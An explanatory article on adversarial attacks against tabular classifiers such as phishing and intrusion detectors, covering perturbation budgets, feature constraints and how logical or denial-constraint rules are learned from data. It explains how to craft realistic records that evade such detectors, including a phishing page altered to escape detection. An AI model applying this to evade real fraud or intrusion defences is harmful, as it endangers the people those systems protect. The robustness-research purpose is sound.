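# Learning feature dependencies from data and enforcing them in adversarial examples

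## What are feature dependencies, and why do they matter to adversarial attacks?

A tabular classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each row of a table to a class. Each row describes one thing, such as a web page, a loan application or a network connection, and each column holds one of its features. For example, a phishing detector may take the length of a page's web address, the number of digits in that address and the share of links that lead to other sites, and label the page "phishing" or "legitimate". Banks use these models to score credit and catch fraud, hospitals use them to support diagnosis, and network operators use them to detect intrusions.

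The columns often depend on one another. A feature dependency is a relationship between two or more features that every genuine record satisfies. For example, UDP and TCP are two protocols for sending data over a network, and only TCP has the control bits called flags, so a flow that uses UDP cannot have TCP flags. Similarly, a web address cannot contain more digits than characters. Some dependencies follow from the rules of a protocol or a business. Others exist because software computes several columns from the same object. For example, a web address's length and digit count both come from one string.

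An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani et al., 2025) traces the standard definition to work on images. Under that definition, given a classifier $f$ and a record $x$ whose true class is $y$, an altered record $x'$ is adversarial if $f(x') \neq y$ and $x'$ is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, whether or not such a record could exist.

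### How an attack takes a step

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute how the output responds to each input. An attacker with black-box access can only submit records and observe the model's outputs. White-box access is the worst case for the defender, so robustness studies often assume it.

The attacker also has a perturbation budget, which limits how many features the attack may change, or by how much. Three norms can express this limit. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the features that change, the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance between the original and modified records, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature. If an attack adds 3 to one feature and subtracts 4 from another, the $\ell_0$ norm of the change is 2, the $\ell_2$ norm is 5 and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 4.

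Many attacks on tables descend from projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test for image classifiers. One step of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, which grows as the model, with parameters $\theta$, does worse on the true class $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each feature raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and drops the size, so each feature with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of changes within the budget, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, this means clipping each feature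 to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. With a step of 2 and a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 can go to 102, then 104, but never past 108.

### What goes wrong on a table

This recipe is reasonable for images. Every pixel has the same scale and can take any value from 0 to 255 regardless of its neighbours, and Mądry and colleagues chose the budget to represent visual similarity. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* that work on images assumes the attacker can change features arbitrarily and independently of one another. This assumption does not hold for tabular data.

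A recent experiment shows how badly the assumption can fail. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran HopSkipJump, a black-box attack from image research, on a model that detects intrusions from four features of a network flow. One feature, the state of the connection, is categorical and stored as a one-hot code, with one column per possible state, a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. The attack put values as high as 247,739 into those columns. It also produced more than 8,000 active states across 1,000 records, which should have had one each.

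After the attack, the same team rounded whole-number features and, within each category, set the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0. This made every record well-formed again, but it handles the protocol and the connection state separately, so a UDP flow can still acquire a state that only TCP connections have. Silva and colleagues leave dependencies between features to future work.

A defender can reject impossible records, since no honest user could have produced them. In *TabularBench*, a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) imagine a monitoring system that quarantines any input that breaks a constraint. Impossible records also distort measurements of robustness. An evaluator who counts them as successful attacks makes the model look weaker than it is. But if the attack ignores the constraints and the evaluator discards the impossible results afterwards,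 the model looks stronger than it is, because the attack wasn't searching for possible records. Silva and colleagues encountered this second error. Their model's worst-case robustness score was 73 out of 100 against the unadapted image attacks, but 13 against the adapted versions together with an attack built for tables.

### Three kinds of limit

An attacker cannot change some features, such as a loan applicant's date of birth or a patient's blood group. Researchers call this restriction a mutability constraint. An attack satisfies it by masking those features so that no step changes them.

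*Structure constraints* limit one feature or its encoding. Age is a whole number between, say, 0 and 120, a transaction amount is positive, and a one-hot code has exactly one 1. Clipping, rounding and picking the largest entry enforce most of these constraints. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) splits this group into boundary constraints and type constraints, which gives it four kinds of constraints in all.

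A *relation constraint* is a formal statement of how the values of several features depend on each other. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a credit table in which total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk models, likewise lists arithmetic relationships among loan fields as something an attack must preserve.

Relation constraints are harder to satisfy than the others because correcting each column separately isn't enough. For example, changing only one of the three amounts in the debt equation always breaks it, so a valid attack on those columns must change at least two, which an $\ell_0$ budget of 1 doesn't allow. When several rules share a feature, fixing a violation of one can break another.

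Attacks should respect these limits because, as *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* points out, any feature vector computed from a real object satisfies all the true constraints by construction. A vector that breaks one therefore corresponds to no real object. However, a vector may satisfy every known constraint even if nobody can build an object that has those features.

### The attack objective, with numbers

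With $T$ for the rule set, meaning all the relation constraints learned from one dataset, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, state the attacker's problem as follows. Given a record $x$ of class $y$, find a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad x+\delta \models T, \qquad \mathrm{Cost}(\delta) \leq B$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $B$ is the budget. Image attacks lack the middle condition. A record complies when it satisfies every constraint in $T$. Sheatsley and colleagues earlier set up nearly the same problem, but their attacker looks for the smallest change that works within the budget, while the attacker in *CaFA* accepts any change that the budget allows.

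For example, Ben-Tov and colleagues tested an attack on a real phishing page from PhishTank, a public archive of phishing sites. The page's address had 112 characters, 15 of them digits. One rule the team wrote by hand for such pages is that the address must have fewer digits than characters. In the page's record, the attack raised the address length to 113, lowered the digit count to 14, and switched on a third feature that records whether the page submits information by e-mail. The altered record still satisfies the rule, since 14 is less than 113, but the detector no longer recognized the page as phishing. The change has an $\ell_0$ norm of 3 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1.

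Suppose instead that plain PGD attacks the same record with a step of one character and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 50, and that the gradient keeps pointing towards shorter addresses with more digits. After 48 steps the record has 64 characters and 63 digits, which is peculiar but allowed. After 49 steps it has 63 characters and 64 digits, which is impossible. Each value is ordinary on its own, so the record violates no structure constraint, and the projection in the PGD formula leaves the point unchanged because it is still within the budget.

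An attack can break a dependency even with a small perturbation budget. Under another of the hand-written rules, the share of a page's links that are external and the share that are empty or lead back to the page itself cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. If the shares are 40 and 60 per cent, raising either by one percentage point breaks the rule.

To score an attack over many records, researchers count two things separately and then together. Suppose that an attack alters ten records, all of which the model classified correctly beforehand, with these results:

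| | Complies with $T$ | Breaks $T$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Still classified correctly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The ordinary attack success rate is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. The compliance rate is 50 per cent. The feasible success rate, the share of attacked records that end up both misclassified and compliant, is 4 out of 10:

$$\text{feasible success rate} = \frac{|\{x : f(x+\delta_x) \neq y \ \text{and}\ x+\delta_x \models T\}|}{\text{number of records attacked}}$$

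where $\delta_x$ is the change that the attack made to record $x$. Nobody can work this figure out from the other two rates alone. With eight misclassified and five compliant records out of ten, the overlap could be anywhere from three to five.

The feasible success rate also depends on $T$. Deleting every rule in the toy example raises the rate to 80 per cent, even though the attack and the model are the same. Rates from two papers that use different rule sets therefore measure different things, even on the same data. A low rate may also reflect rules that wrongly reject genuine records.

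### Why the rules come from data

An expert can quickly write down the rule about digits and characters, but it is hard to find all such rules in every field where somebody wants to test a model. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that domains stack one layer of abstraction on another, which frustrates attempts to list the constraints by hand. The number of possible feature pairs supports their argument. In *TabularBench*, the phishing dataset has 63 features and 1,953 pairs, and the botnet dataset has 756 features and 285,390 pairs, not counting rules that involve three or more features. Simonetto and colleagues use 14 constraints for the phishing dataset and 360 for the botnet dataset. They found five public datasets that met their criteria, one of which was that the relationships between features be available or inferable from the features' definitions.

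Structure constraints are easier to specify, because whoever designed the features already chose their types and ranges. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which applies the *CaFA* attack to another family of models, makes the same distinction: structure constraints come from feature engineering, while relation constraints are hard to specify and must be learned from the data. A learned constraint may be wrong, since a pattern that holds in one dataset may be an accident of that dataset. Experts can also be wrong. For example, the rule about link shares looks like plain arithmetic, but 0.1 per cent of the records in the phishing dataset break it.

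Most researchers have avoided the problem or solved it by hand. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2025 and found 53 studies that propose attacks on tabular models. Of these, 38 enforce structure constraints, 33 respect features that the attacker cannot change, and 28 account for relationships between features. Only 13 do all three. Of the 28 studies that account for relationships, 19 enforce them explicitly and 13 do so indirectly, usually with a generative model that they expect to imitate the data closely enough (some do both). Fourteen of the 19 use rules that people wrote. The other five, fewer than a tenth of all the studies, extract rules from data automatically, though one of them also uses manual inspection.

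Some newer work still leaves out the relationships between features. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attacks large pretrained models for tabular data on two network intrusion datasets. It lets the attacker change any feature and says future evaluations should enforce cross-feature constraints.

### Learn, perturb, repair

Methods that do learn the rules mostly follow the outline that Sheatsley and colleagues laid down in 2021 and Ben-Tov and colleagues kept:

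1. **Learn.** An algorithm derives the rule set $T$ from genuine records. This happens once per dataset, before any attack.
2. **Perturb.** For each record, an attack such as PGD looks for a nearby point that the model misclassifies. Versions made for tables keep to the structure constraints along the way.
3. **Repair.** A solver checks the result against $T$. If the record breaks a rule, the solver changes some of its features until every rule holds.

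Both papers call the third step projection. It differs from the $\Pi$ in the PGD formula, which enforces the budget but does not take $T$ into account. Some attacks merge the second and third steps by adding a penalty for broken rules to the loss.

Repairing a record can undo the attack, because it changes the feature values again. The solver can make the impossible address with 63 characters and 64 digits compliant by lowering the digit count to 62. But the attack set the count to 64 because that value raised the model's loss, and at 62 the model may well classify the page correctly again.

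## How can logical rules be learned from valid records alone?

The training set of a phishing or intrusion detector contains records of real events, but no examples labeled as impossible. A rule learner therefore has to infer which records are impossible from the valid ones. The simplest approach is to note which values appear together.

### Rules from co-occurrence

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, took this approach with network traffic. They start from a *primary feature*, meaning one whose value limits the values that other features can take. They picked the transport protocol by hand, since they knew that services and packet flags depend on it. Each rule then has the form

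$$x_k \Rightarrow (x_1 \in Y_1) \wedge (x_2 \in Y_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n \in Y_n)$$

Here $x_k$ is one value of the primary feature, such as "the flow uses UDP", $\wedge$ means "and", and $Y_i$ is the set of values that feature $i$ may take in such a flow. An algorithm builds these sets from the training data, allowing a value alongside a protocol if at least one training record contains both.

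The team ran this on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of an intrusion detection dataset from 1999. One-hot encoding the categories gives the model 123 input columns. The method found that 112 of them can be active in a TCP flow, but only 27 in a UDP flow and 29 in a flow using ICMP, the protocol that carries network error messages. The UDP flows in the data use only five services and always end in the same connection state. An attacker who wants to disguise a UDP flow without changing its protocol can therefore alter far fewer columns than with a TCP flow.

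This method needs somebody to choose the primary feature. Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether they could use correlations to choose it instead, reasoning that a primary feature should correlate with most of the others. Timing features ranked slightly above the protocol, mainly because several of them are near-duplicates. For example, one column gives the share of connections that go to the same service and another the share that go to different services. The team expects that removing such duplicates would let the test find primary features automatically.

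A second weakness is that every rule has the primary feature on its left side, so the method cannot express a dependency between two other columns, such as a service whose connections only end in certain states.

### Deleting whatever a record contradicts

In 2021 Sheatsley and colleagues dropped the primary feature and adopted an algorithm from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), an early and influential mathematical account of learning from examples. The rules are in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF), which has three layers. A *literal* is a simple test on one feature. A *clause* joins literals with "or", so a record satisfies it by passing at least one test. The rule set joins clauses with "and", so a record complies only if it satisfies every clause.

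The algorithm is short:

1. List every clause that the features allow.
2. Go through the records, and delete each clause that a record violates.
3. Keep the clauses that remain.

Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate it with two true-or-false features. Suppose that $x_1$ means "the flow uses TCP" and $x_2$ means "the flow has TCP's urgent flag set". With $\vee$ for "or" and $\neg$ for "not", there are four candidate clauses:

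$$(x_1 \vee x_2), \quad (x_1 \vee \neg x_2), \quad (\neg x_1 \vee x_2), \quad (\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$$

Each one bans a single combination. The first bans flows where both features are false. So the algorithm starts with every combination banned, and each record removes the bans it contradicts.

The paper's example has two records, one with both features false and one with both true. The first record deletes $(x_1 \vee x_2)$ and the second deletes $(\neg x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$. The two remaining clauses require $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be equal, so every TCP flow would need the urgent flag. This is too strict, since most TCP flows don't have it. Adding an ordinary TCP flow without the flag deletes $(\neg x_1 \vee x_2)$. The only clause left, $(x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$, gives the real dependency, that a flow has the urgent flag only if it uses TCP.

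### Why valid records are enough, and why one bad record is too many

The algorithm deletes a candidate rule when a valid record violates it. This removes a false rule as soon as the data contains a valid record that the rule forbids, and it never removes a true rule, because every valid record satisfies it. Impossible records would add nothing, because any rule that such a record violates is correct to forbid it.

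The algorithm treats every candidate clause as true until a record contradicts it, so it can keep false clauses. For example, if the training data contain no TCP flow without the urgent flag, the algorithm keeps the false clause that every TCP flow has the flag, and the rule set rejects ordinary traffic. In terms of soundness and completeness, clean data and a full list of candidates ensure that the rule set never accepts an impossible record, but it accepts all genuine records only if the data contain a counterexample to every false clause.

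Valiant proved how many records this takes. *A theory of the learnable* (2018), a blog post that summarizes his paper, gives the bound for clauses of at most $m$ literals over $t$ true-or-false variables:

$$L \leq 2h\left((2t)^{m+1} + \ln h\right)$$

With $L$ random valid records, the learned rules wrongly reject at most a fraction $1/h$ of genuine records, with probability at least $1 - 1/h$. For ten variables and $h = 20$, $L$ is about 320,000 if clauses have up to two literals and about 8 quadrillion if they have up to ten. Sheatsley and colleagues use clauses of the longer kind, with a literal for every feature. The bound is for the worst case, and learning from real data may take far fewer records, but the bound gives no practical assurance for clauses this long.

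The algorithm also relies on clean data. Suppose a logging fault produces one UDP flow with the urgent flag set. That record violates $(x_1 \vee \neg x_2)$, so the algorithm deletes the one correct clause, and later valid records cannot restore it. Ben-Tov and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer methods that tolerate exceptions, since one malformed row can eliminate a rule that holds for at least 99 per cent of records. For example, elimination would delete any clause that exactly states the phishing rule about link shares, because a few pages in the dataset break it.

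Sheatsley and colleagues suggest logging which clauses each record removes, so that deleted clauses can be restored. They propose this for networks that change over time, as when a service stops supporting a protocol. If an expert decides that an old record no longer reflects the network, the log shows which clauses to restore, except those that another record also contradicts. The log would also help with a faulty record, but only after somebody has identified the record as faulty.

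### A worked example: protocol and service

Most tables contain features with more than two values, so Sheatsley and colleagues define a literal as a test of whether a feature's value is in a list. A list can't be empty, and it can't contain every value, since every record would then pass the test. Because no list is empty, each clause has one literal for every feature.

The main example has two features. The protocol $x_1$ is 0 for TCP or 1 for UDP. The service $x_2$ is A for SSH (remote login), B for DNS (looking up internet addresses) or C for NTP (setting clocks). In the example, SSH runs only over TCP, NTP runs only over UDP, and DNS can use either. The data consist of the four valid combinations: (0, A), (0, B), (1, B) and (1, C).

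There are two possible lists of protocols, {0} and {1}, and six possible lists of services, which makes 12 candidate clauses. The table shows a record that deletes each one:

| Service list $S$ | $x_1 \in \{0\} \vee x_2 \in S$ | $x_1 \in \{1\} \vee x_2 \in S$ |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | (1, B) | (0, B) |
| {B} | (1, C) | (0, A) |
| {C} | (1, B) | (0, A) |
| {A, B} | (1, C) | **kept** |
| {A, C} | (1, B) | (0, B) |
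| {B, C} | **kept** | (0, A) |

To see why only two clauses remain, take the middle column. Every TCP record satisfies these clauses through the first literal, whatever its service. A UDP record can satisfy them only through its service, and the UDP records have services B and C. The list must therefore contain both, and {B, C} is the only list that does. In the right-hand column the TCP records play the same part, and their services A and B leave only {A, B}. The learned rule set is

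$$(x_1 \in \{0\} \vee x_2 \in \{B, C\}) \wedge (x_1 \in \{1\} \vee x_2 \in \{A, B\})$$

In words, a UDP flow carries DNS or NTP, and a TCP flow carries SSH or DNS. The first clause rejects SSH over UDP, the second rejects NTP over TCP, and all four valid combinations pass.

Now suppose that each list may hold only one value. The candidates are then the six clauses in the top three rows. Records in the data violate all six, so they are deleted, and the empty rule set that remains accepts every record, including SSH over UDP. The dependency is still in the data, but clauses of this form can't express it. Because DNS runs over both protocols, each protocol allows two services, and any clause that names only one of them is violated by a record with the other.

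### How the length of the lists changes the rules

Sheatsley and colleagues write $k$ for the maximum number of values in a list. (Valiant uses the same letter for the number of literals in a clause, which is $m$ in the bound above.) A second example shows what $k$ does. One feature takes the values A to D and the other takes 1 to 4, so there are 16 possible records. The data contain four of them: (A, 4), (B, 4), (C, 4) and (D, 1). The results for lists of exactly $k$ values are:

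| $k$ | Candidate clauses | Clauses kept | Records accepted | Accepted but not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 7 of 16 | (D, 2), (D, 3), (D, 4) |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 5 of 16 | (D, 4) |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 of 16 | none |

With $k = 1$ the only remaining clause is $(x_1 \in \{D\} \vee x_2 \in \{4\})$. It captures the main pattern, that $x_2$ is 4 whenever $x_1$ is not D, but it allows any value of $x_2$ when $x_1$ is D. With $k = 3$ the rule set accepts only the four training records.

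The same thing happens whenever every feature has $n$ values and $k = n - 1$. Each list then leaves out exactly one value, so the only record that violates a clause is the one that takes the omitted value in every feature. There is thus one clause for each possible record. Learning deletes the clause that each training record violates, and the remaining clauses ban every record outside the training set, which amounts to memorization. The rule set is perfectly sound if the data are clean, but an attacker who obeys the rules could submit only exact copies of training records.

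Sheatsley and colleagues also prove that raising $k$ never makes the rules more permissive. Suppose that the rule set for some $k$ below $n - 1$ rejects a record $e$. Then it contains a clause whose lists all lack $e$'s values. Add one more value to every list, again avoiding $e$'s value. There is always one to add, because each list holds fewer than $n - 1$ values. The longer clause still rejects $e$. It is also easier to satisfy than the shorter one, so no training record deletes it, and it belongs to the rule set for $k + 1$. That rule set therefore rejects $e$ as well. With $\psi_k$ for the set of records rejected at $k$,

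$$\psi_1 \subseteq \psi_2 \subseteq \dots \subseteq \psi_{n-1}$$

When every feature is binary, $n - 1$ is 1, so the two extremes coincide. In the urgent-flag example, $k = 1$ is both the most permissive setting and the one that memorizes the data, which is why two records produced such strict rules.

### What a clause with one value per feature can catch

The team set $k = 1$ in its experiments, so each clause names one value for each feature. A record satisfies the clause if it matches at least one of these values and violates it otherwise.

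A clause like this is hard to break with a small change. Suppose a training record matches a clause in three of its eleven features. An attack must change all three to violate the clause. An attack that changes only one feature can violate only the clauses that the record matched in that feature alone.

Such a clause is also easily removed from the rule set. With eleven features of four values each, it rejects $3^{11}$, or about 177,000, of the 4.2 million possible records, and a single training record among those deletes it. Whether the rule set rejects an impossible pair of values may therefore depend on the values in the other nine columns.

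The setting $k = 1$ is meant to model the "worst-case adversary", the attacker whom the rules constrain least. The reasoning is that if constraints hinder even this attacker, stricter rules would hinder any attacker more. The proof supports the claim that $k = 1$ accepts the most records, but only among rule sets that this procedure can learn, so a real attacker may have more freedom than the modelled one. The rule set still contains clauses that merely lack a counterexample, and these can reject genuine records that a real attacker could produce. The rule set can also accept impossible records, such as SSH over UDP, and an attack that ends on one of them is wrongly counted as feasible.

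Setting $k = 1$ also keeps the number of candidate clauses manageable. Ben-Tov and colleagues, who reimplemented the method as a baseline, call every other setting practically intractable. For eleven features with four values each, $k = 1$ gives $4^{11}$, or about 4.2 million, candidate clauses. Allowing lists of any permitted length gives each feature 14 possible lists, for a total of $14^{11}$, or about 4 trillion, candidates.

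### Turning numbers into bins

A continuous feature can take thousands of values, so a literal that names one exact value would be useless. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore group each continuous feature's values into bins and treat the bins as categories. They use OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points without a preset number of groups, because choosing the number of bins in advance would assume some knowledge of the constraints.

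Clustering can also expose gaps in the data. For example, packets on the internet tend to be either small or large. If a dataset has no packets of intermediate size, the method can treat those sizes as impossible. This again presumes that whatever is missing from the data cannot happen. The presumption is weaker here because intermediate values may just be rare.

Ben-Tov and colleagues got better results by replacing OPTICS with k-means, which divides the values into a preset number of groups. They used six bins per continuous feature for the phishing data and four for the bank marketing and income datasets.

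Either way, the rules cannot capture differences within a bin. In the earlier example, a web address can have 64 characters and 63 digits, but not 63 characters and 64 digits. If one bin covers lengths from 60 to 79 and another covers digit counts from 50 to 69, both records fall in the same bins, so any rule set that accepts the first also accepts the second. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that this matters most for small perturbations, which many attacks aim for, because changing a few characters often leaves every value in its original bin. Narrower bins would help, but with ten binned features, going from four bins to eight multiplies the number of $k = 1$ candidates by $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

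### How many rules, and at what cost

With $k = 1$, Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,330 clauses from NSL-KDD, roughly half of about 10,000 candidates, and 1,995 from the phishing dataset, roughly a quarter of about 8,400. Ben-Tov and colleagues obtained about 51,000 clauses from the bank data. These counts are a poor measure of how many real dependencies a domain has, because one dependency can appear in many overlapping clauses.

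Sheatsley and colleagues learned these rules from the full datasets, including the test records that they later attacked. Every unaltered test record therefore satisfies the rules by construction, so any violation after an attack results from the attack. When they learned from the training records alone, they got 5,874 and 2,143 clauses. These counts are higher than those from the full datasets, as expected, because additional records can delete clauses but never add them. The difference also means that some genuine test records violate rules learned from the training data alone.

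The running time is proportional to the number of records multiplied by the number of candidate clauses. The team measured three datasets, the last of which records denial-of-service attacks:

| Dataset | Records | Candidate clauses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 150,000 | 10,000 | 180 s |
| Phishing | 10,000 | 8,400 | 7 s |
| CICDDoS2019 | 2.5 million | 13,000 | 4,560 s |

This comes to about a tenth of a microsecond for each pair of record and clause. The times exclude clustering with OPTICS, which compares every pair of points and took far longer. With clustering included, the whole process took just over three days for NSL-KDD and about one day for the phishing data. Clustering only a sample of the records might shorten this. With a random 1 per cent of the NSL-KDD training records, OPTICS consistently found 16 of the 18 clusters it found with the full set.

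The number of features limits the algorithm more than the number of records does. Doubling the records doubles the running time, but so does adding one binary feature, and adding a feature with four values quadruples it. The team estimated 39,500 seconds, or about 11 hours, for a dataset with 46,000 records and 7.6 million candidates. NSL-KDD originally has 41 features. Even if all were binary, there would be $2^{41}$ candidates, and the algorithm would need more than a thousand years at the measured speed.

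Sheatsley and colleagues reply that a well-formed dataset should have exponentially more records than features, in which case the time grows only with the square of the number of records. But many real datasets aren't well-formed in this way, and their own became tractable only after they removed most of the features. They cut the phishing data from 48 features to 10 and still classified more than 94 per cent of pages correctly. They cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, and accuracy fell from 77 to 70 per cent. The 11 they kept include the state of the connection and the number of bytes sent, but not the protocol or the service, so none of the 5,330 learned clauses can encode the rule that SSH needs TCP, or that a UDP flow has no TCP flags.

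## How do database methods find rules that allow exceptions?

Database researchers also learn rules from records, mostly to find errors. When a company merges customer data from several sources, some addresses and salaries will be wrong, and the company can look for them in the records that break a rule nearly all the others satisfy. The program that finds the rules, called a miner, learns from the same faulty data, so it must tolerate exceptions. Ben-Tov and colleagues chose such a miner for CaFA, their attack system. The miner also works on raw values, so nobody has to sort numbers into bins first.

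### Rules about pairs of records

Chu, Ilyas and Papotti (2013), in *Discovering Denial Constraints*, use a table of US tax records as their example. One of its rules is that if two people live in the same state, the one who earns less cannot have the higher tax rate. A denial constraint expresses this by naming the combination that must never occur:

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\ \neg\,(x.\text{state} = x'.\text{state} \,\wedge\, x.\text{salary} < x'.\text{salary} \,\wedge\, x.\text{rate} > x'.\text{rate})$$

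The general form, for $m$ comparisons $p_1$ to $p_m$ between two records, is

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\ \neg\,(p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_m)$$

Each comparison uses one of six operators: $=$, $\neq$, $<$, $>$, $\leq$ or $\geq$. Categories have no order, so only $=$ and $\neq$ apply to them. A pair of records violates the rule if all $m$ comparisons hold, and satisfies it otherwise. The order of the records matters, so $(x, x')$ and $(x', x)$ count as two pairs.

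Many familiar database rules fit this form. "No two people share a phone number" needs one comparison, and "people with the same ZIP code live in the same state" needs two. Chu and colleagues also allow comparisons within one record, as in "a person's tax exemption must not exceed their salary", and comparisons with constants, as in "nobody who lives in Denver lives outside Colorado".

### From two records to one

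An attack alters one record at a time, but a denial constraint applies to a pair of records. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore substitute the altered record for $x$ and a training record for $x'$. The values of $x'$ are then known, so the rule limits only $x$.

Take the rule "never a web address no longer than $x'$ with more digits than $x'$":

$$\neg\,(x.\text{length} \leq x'.\text{length} \,\wedge\, x.\text{digits} > x'.\text{digits})$$

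If $x'$ has 20 characters and 10 digits, this becomes $\neg\,(x.\text{length} \leq 20 \wedge x.\text{digits} > 10)$. This means an address of at most 20 characters has at most 10 digits.

Such limits can separate records that fall in the same bins. If the training data contain an address with 70 characters, 63 of them digits, the rule caps the digit count at 63 for addresses of up to 70 characters. This rejects the impossible address with 63 characters and 64 digits but accepts the one with 64 characters and 63 digits. It also rejects a possible address with 66 characters and 64 digits, so the limit only approximates the real dependency.

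A different $x'$ can make the same rule absurd. If $x'$ has 200 characters and no digits, the rule forbids digits in any address of up to 200 characters. A denial constraint applies to all pairs, so a record must pass the test against every training record to comply. Each rule therefore yields as many practical constraints as there are training records. Ben-Tov and colleagues trained on 87 per cent of the 10,000 phishing records, so each rule yields about 8,700 constraints, and 5,000 rules would yield 43.5 million.

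The digit rule as written would fail for many pairs of real addresses, since long addresses often have few digits. To hold for nearly all pairs, it would need further comparisons that limit which pairs it applies to.

### Mining with one corrupt row

CaFA finds its rules with FastADC, a program that Xiao, Tan and colleagues (2022) describe in *Fast Approximate Denial Constraint Discovery*. Their example is a table with one suspicious row. These are three of its seven columns:

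| Record | Food | Type | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | fruit | 1 |
| 2 | apple | vegetable | 2 |
| 3 | banana | fruit | 3 |
| 4 | banana | fruit | 4 |
| 5 | cabbage | vegetable | 6 |

Ideally, the miner would find the rule "never the same food with different types". Records 1 and 2 violate it, presumably because somebody entered the wrong type in record 2. A *hard* rule must hold for every pair of records, so a miner of hard rules discards this one. Longer versions still hold, such as one that forbids the same food with different types only if the two records also share a value in column D. But no two records share a value in that column, so this condition is never met. A *soft* rule may have some exceptions. Two of the 20 ordered pairs violate the short rule, so a miner that allows violations in 10 per cent of pairs keeps it.

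FastADC finds such rules in three steps.

1. **List the comparisons.** For food and type alone there are four: same food, different food, same type and different type. A numerical column would add six.

2. **Collect the evidence.** For each ordered pair of records, FastADC notes which comparisons hold. Many pairs give the same result, so it stores each distinct result once, with a count:

| Food | Type | Ordered pairs |
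|---|---|---|
| different | different | 10 |
| different | same | 6 |
| same | different | 2 |
| same | same | 2 |

3. **Search for minimal rules.** FastADC starts with an empty rule, which every pair violates, and goes through the groups of pairs from largest to smallest. For each group it tries two options: accept the violations, or add a comparison that fails for those pairs. It abandons a branch once the violations must exceed the limit.

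In the example the limit is two violations, so the rule must exclude the group of ten. Adding "same food" excludes it, since those pairs have different foods, and also excludes the group of six. The four remaining violations come from the two apple records and the two banana records, each pair counted in both orders. Adding "different type" removes the banana pairs and gives the rule we wanted, with the two violations that the limit allows.

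But if we add "same type" instead, the apple pairs drop out and two violations again remain, so FastADC would also return the nonsensical rule "never the same food with the same type". A tolerance of 10 per cent is too high for a table in which only four of the 20 ordered pairs share a food. Soft mining can keep a true rule despite bad data, but it can also accept a false one whose counterexamples are rare.

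The search returns only *minimal* rules, where dropping any comparison would push the violations over the limit. Adding a comparison to a valid rule always gives another valid rule, but the longer rule is redundant because it forbids only pairs that the shorter one already forbids.

On larger tables, a small tolerance protects a rule from a single bad row. In a table of $n$ rows, each row belongs to $2(n-1)$ of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, or $2/n$ of them. With a tolerance of 1 per cent and at least 200 rows, one corrupt row cannot remove a rule that the other rows satisfy, whereas under Valiant's elimination algorithm it can.

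### One per cent of what?

Ben-Tov and colleagues set the tolerance at 1 per cent. In describing the method, they apply it to the share of pairs that violate a rule, but in their experimental setup they apply it to the share of training samples. Xiao and colleagues define FastADC's threshold as the number of violating pairs divided by the number of all ordered pairs, so CaFA's 1 per cent refers to pairs.

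The difference can be large. Livshits, Heidari and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Denial Constraints*, compare three measures: the share of pairs that violate a rule, the share of records involved in at least one violation, and the smallest share of records whose removal would make the rule hold exactly. They use a tax table with 15 people, which gives 210 ordered pairs. Its income rule is that within a state, a higher income means higher tax, and its ZIP rule is that one ZIP code never belongs to two states. The measures come out as follows:

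| Rule | Violating pairs | Records involved | Records to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 2 of 210 (0.95%) | 4 of 15 (26.7%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| ZIP rule | 16 of 210 (7.6%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 1 of 15 (6.7%) |

The income rule passes a 1 per cent threshold for pairs but would fail the same threshold for records by a wide margin. The ZIP rule has more violating pairs, but they all come from the record of one person in Illinois, which has a Washington state ZIP code and conflicts with the records of eight people.

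Livshits and colleagues prove that if at most a share $\varepsilon$ of records is involved in violations, at most $2\varepsilon$ of pairs violate the rule. The same bound holds if removing a share $\varepsilon$ of records eliminates all violations. No useful bound exists in the other direction. Suppose a table has 1,000 records and every identity number appears exactly twice. Every record is then involved in a violation of the rule that identity numbers are unique, but only 1,000 of the 999,000 ordered pairs violate it, or 0.1 per cent. A method that tolerates violations in 1 per cent of pairs would therefore accept the rule.

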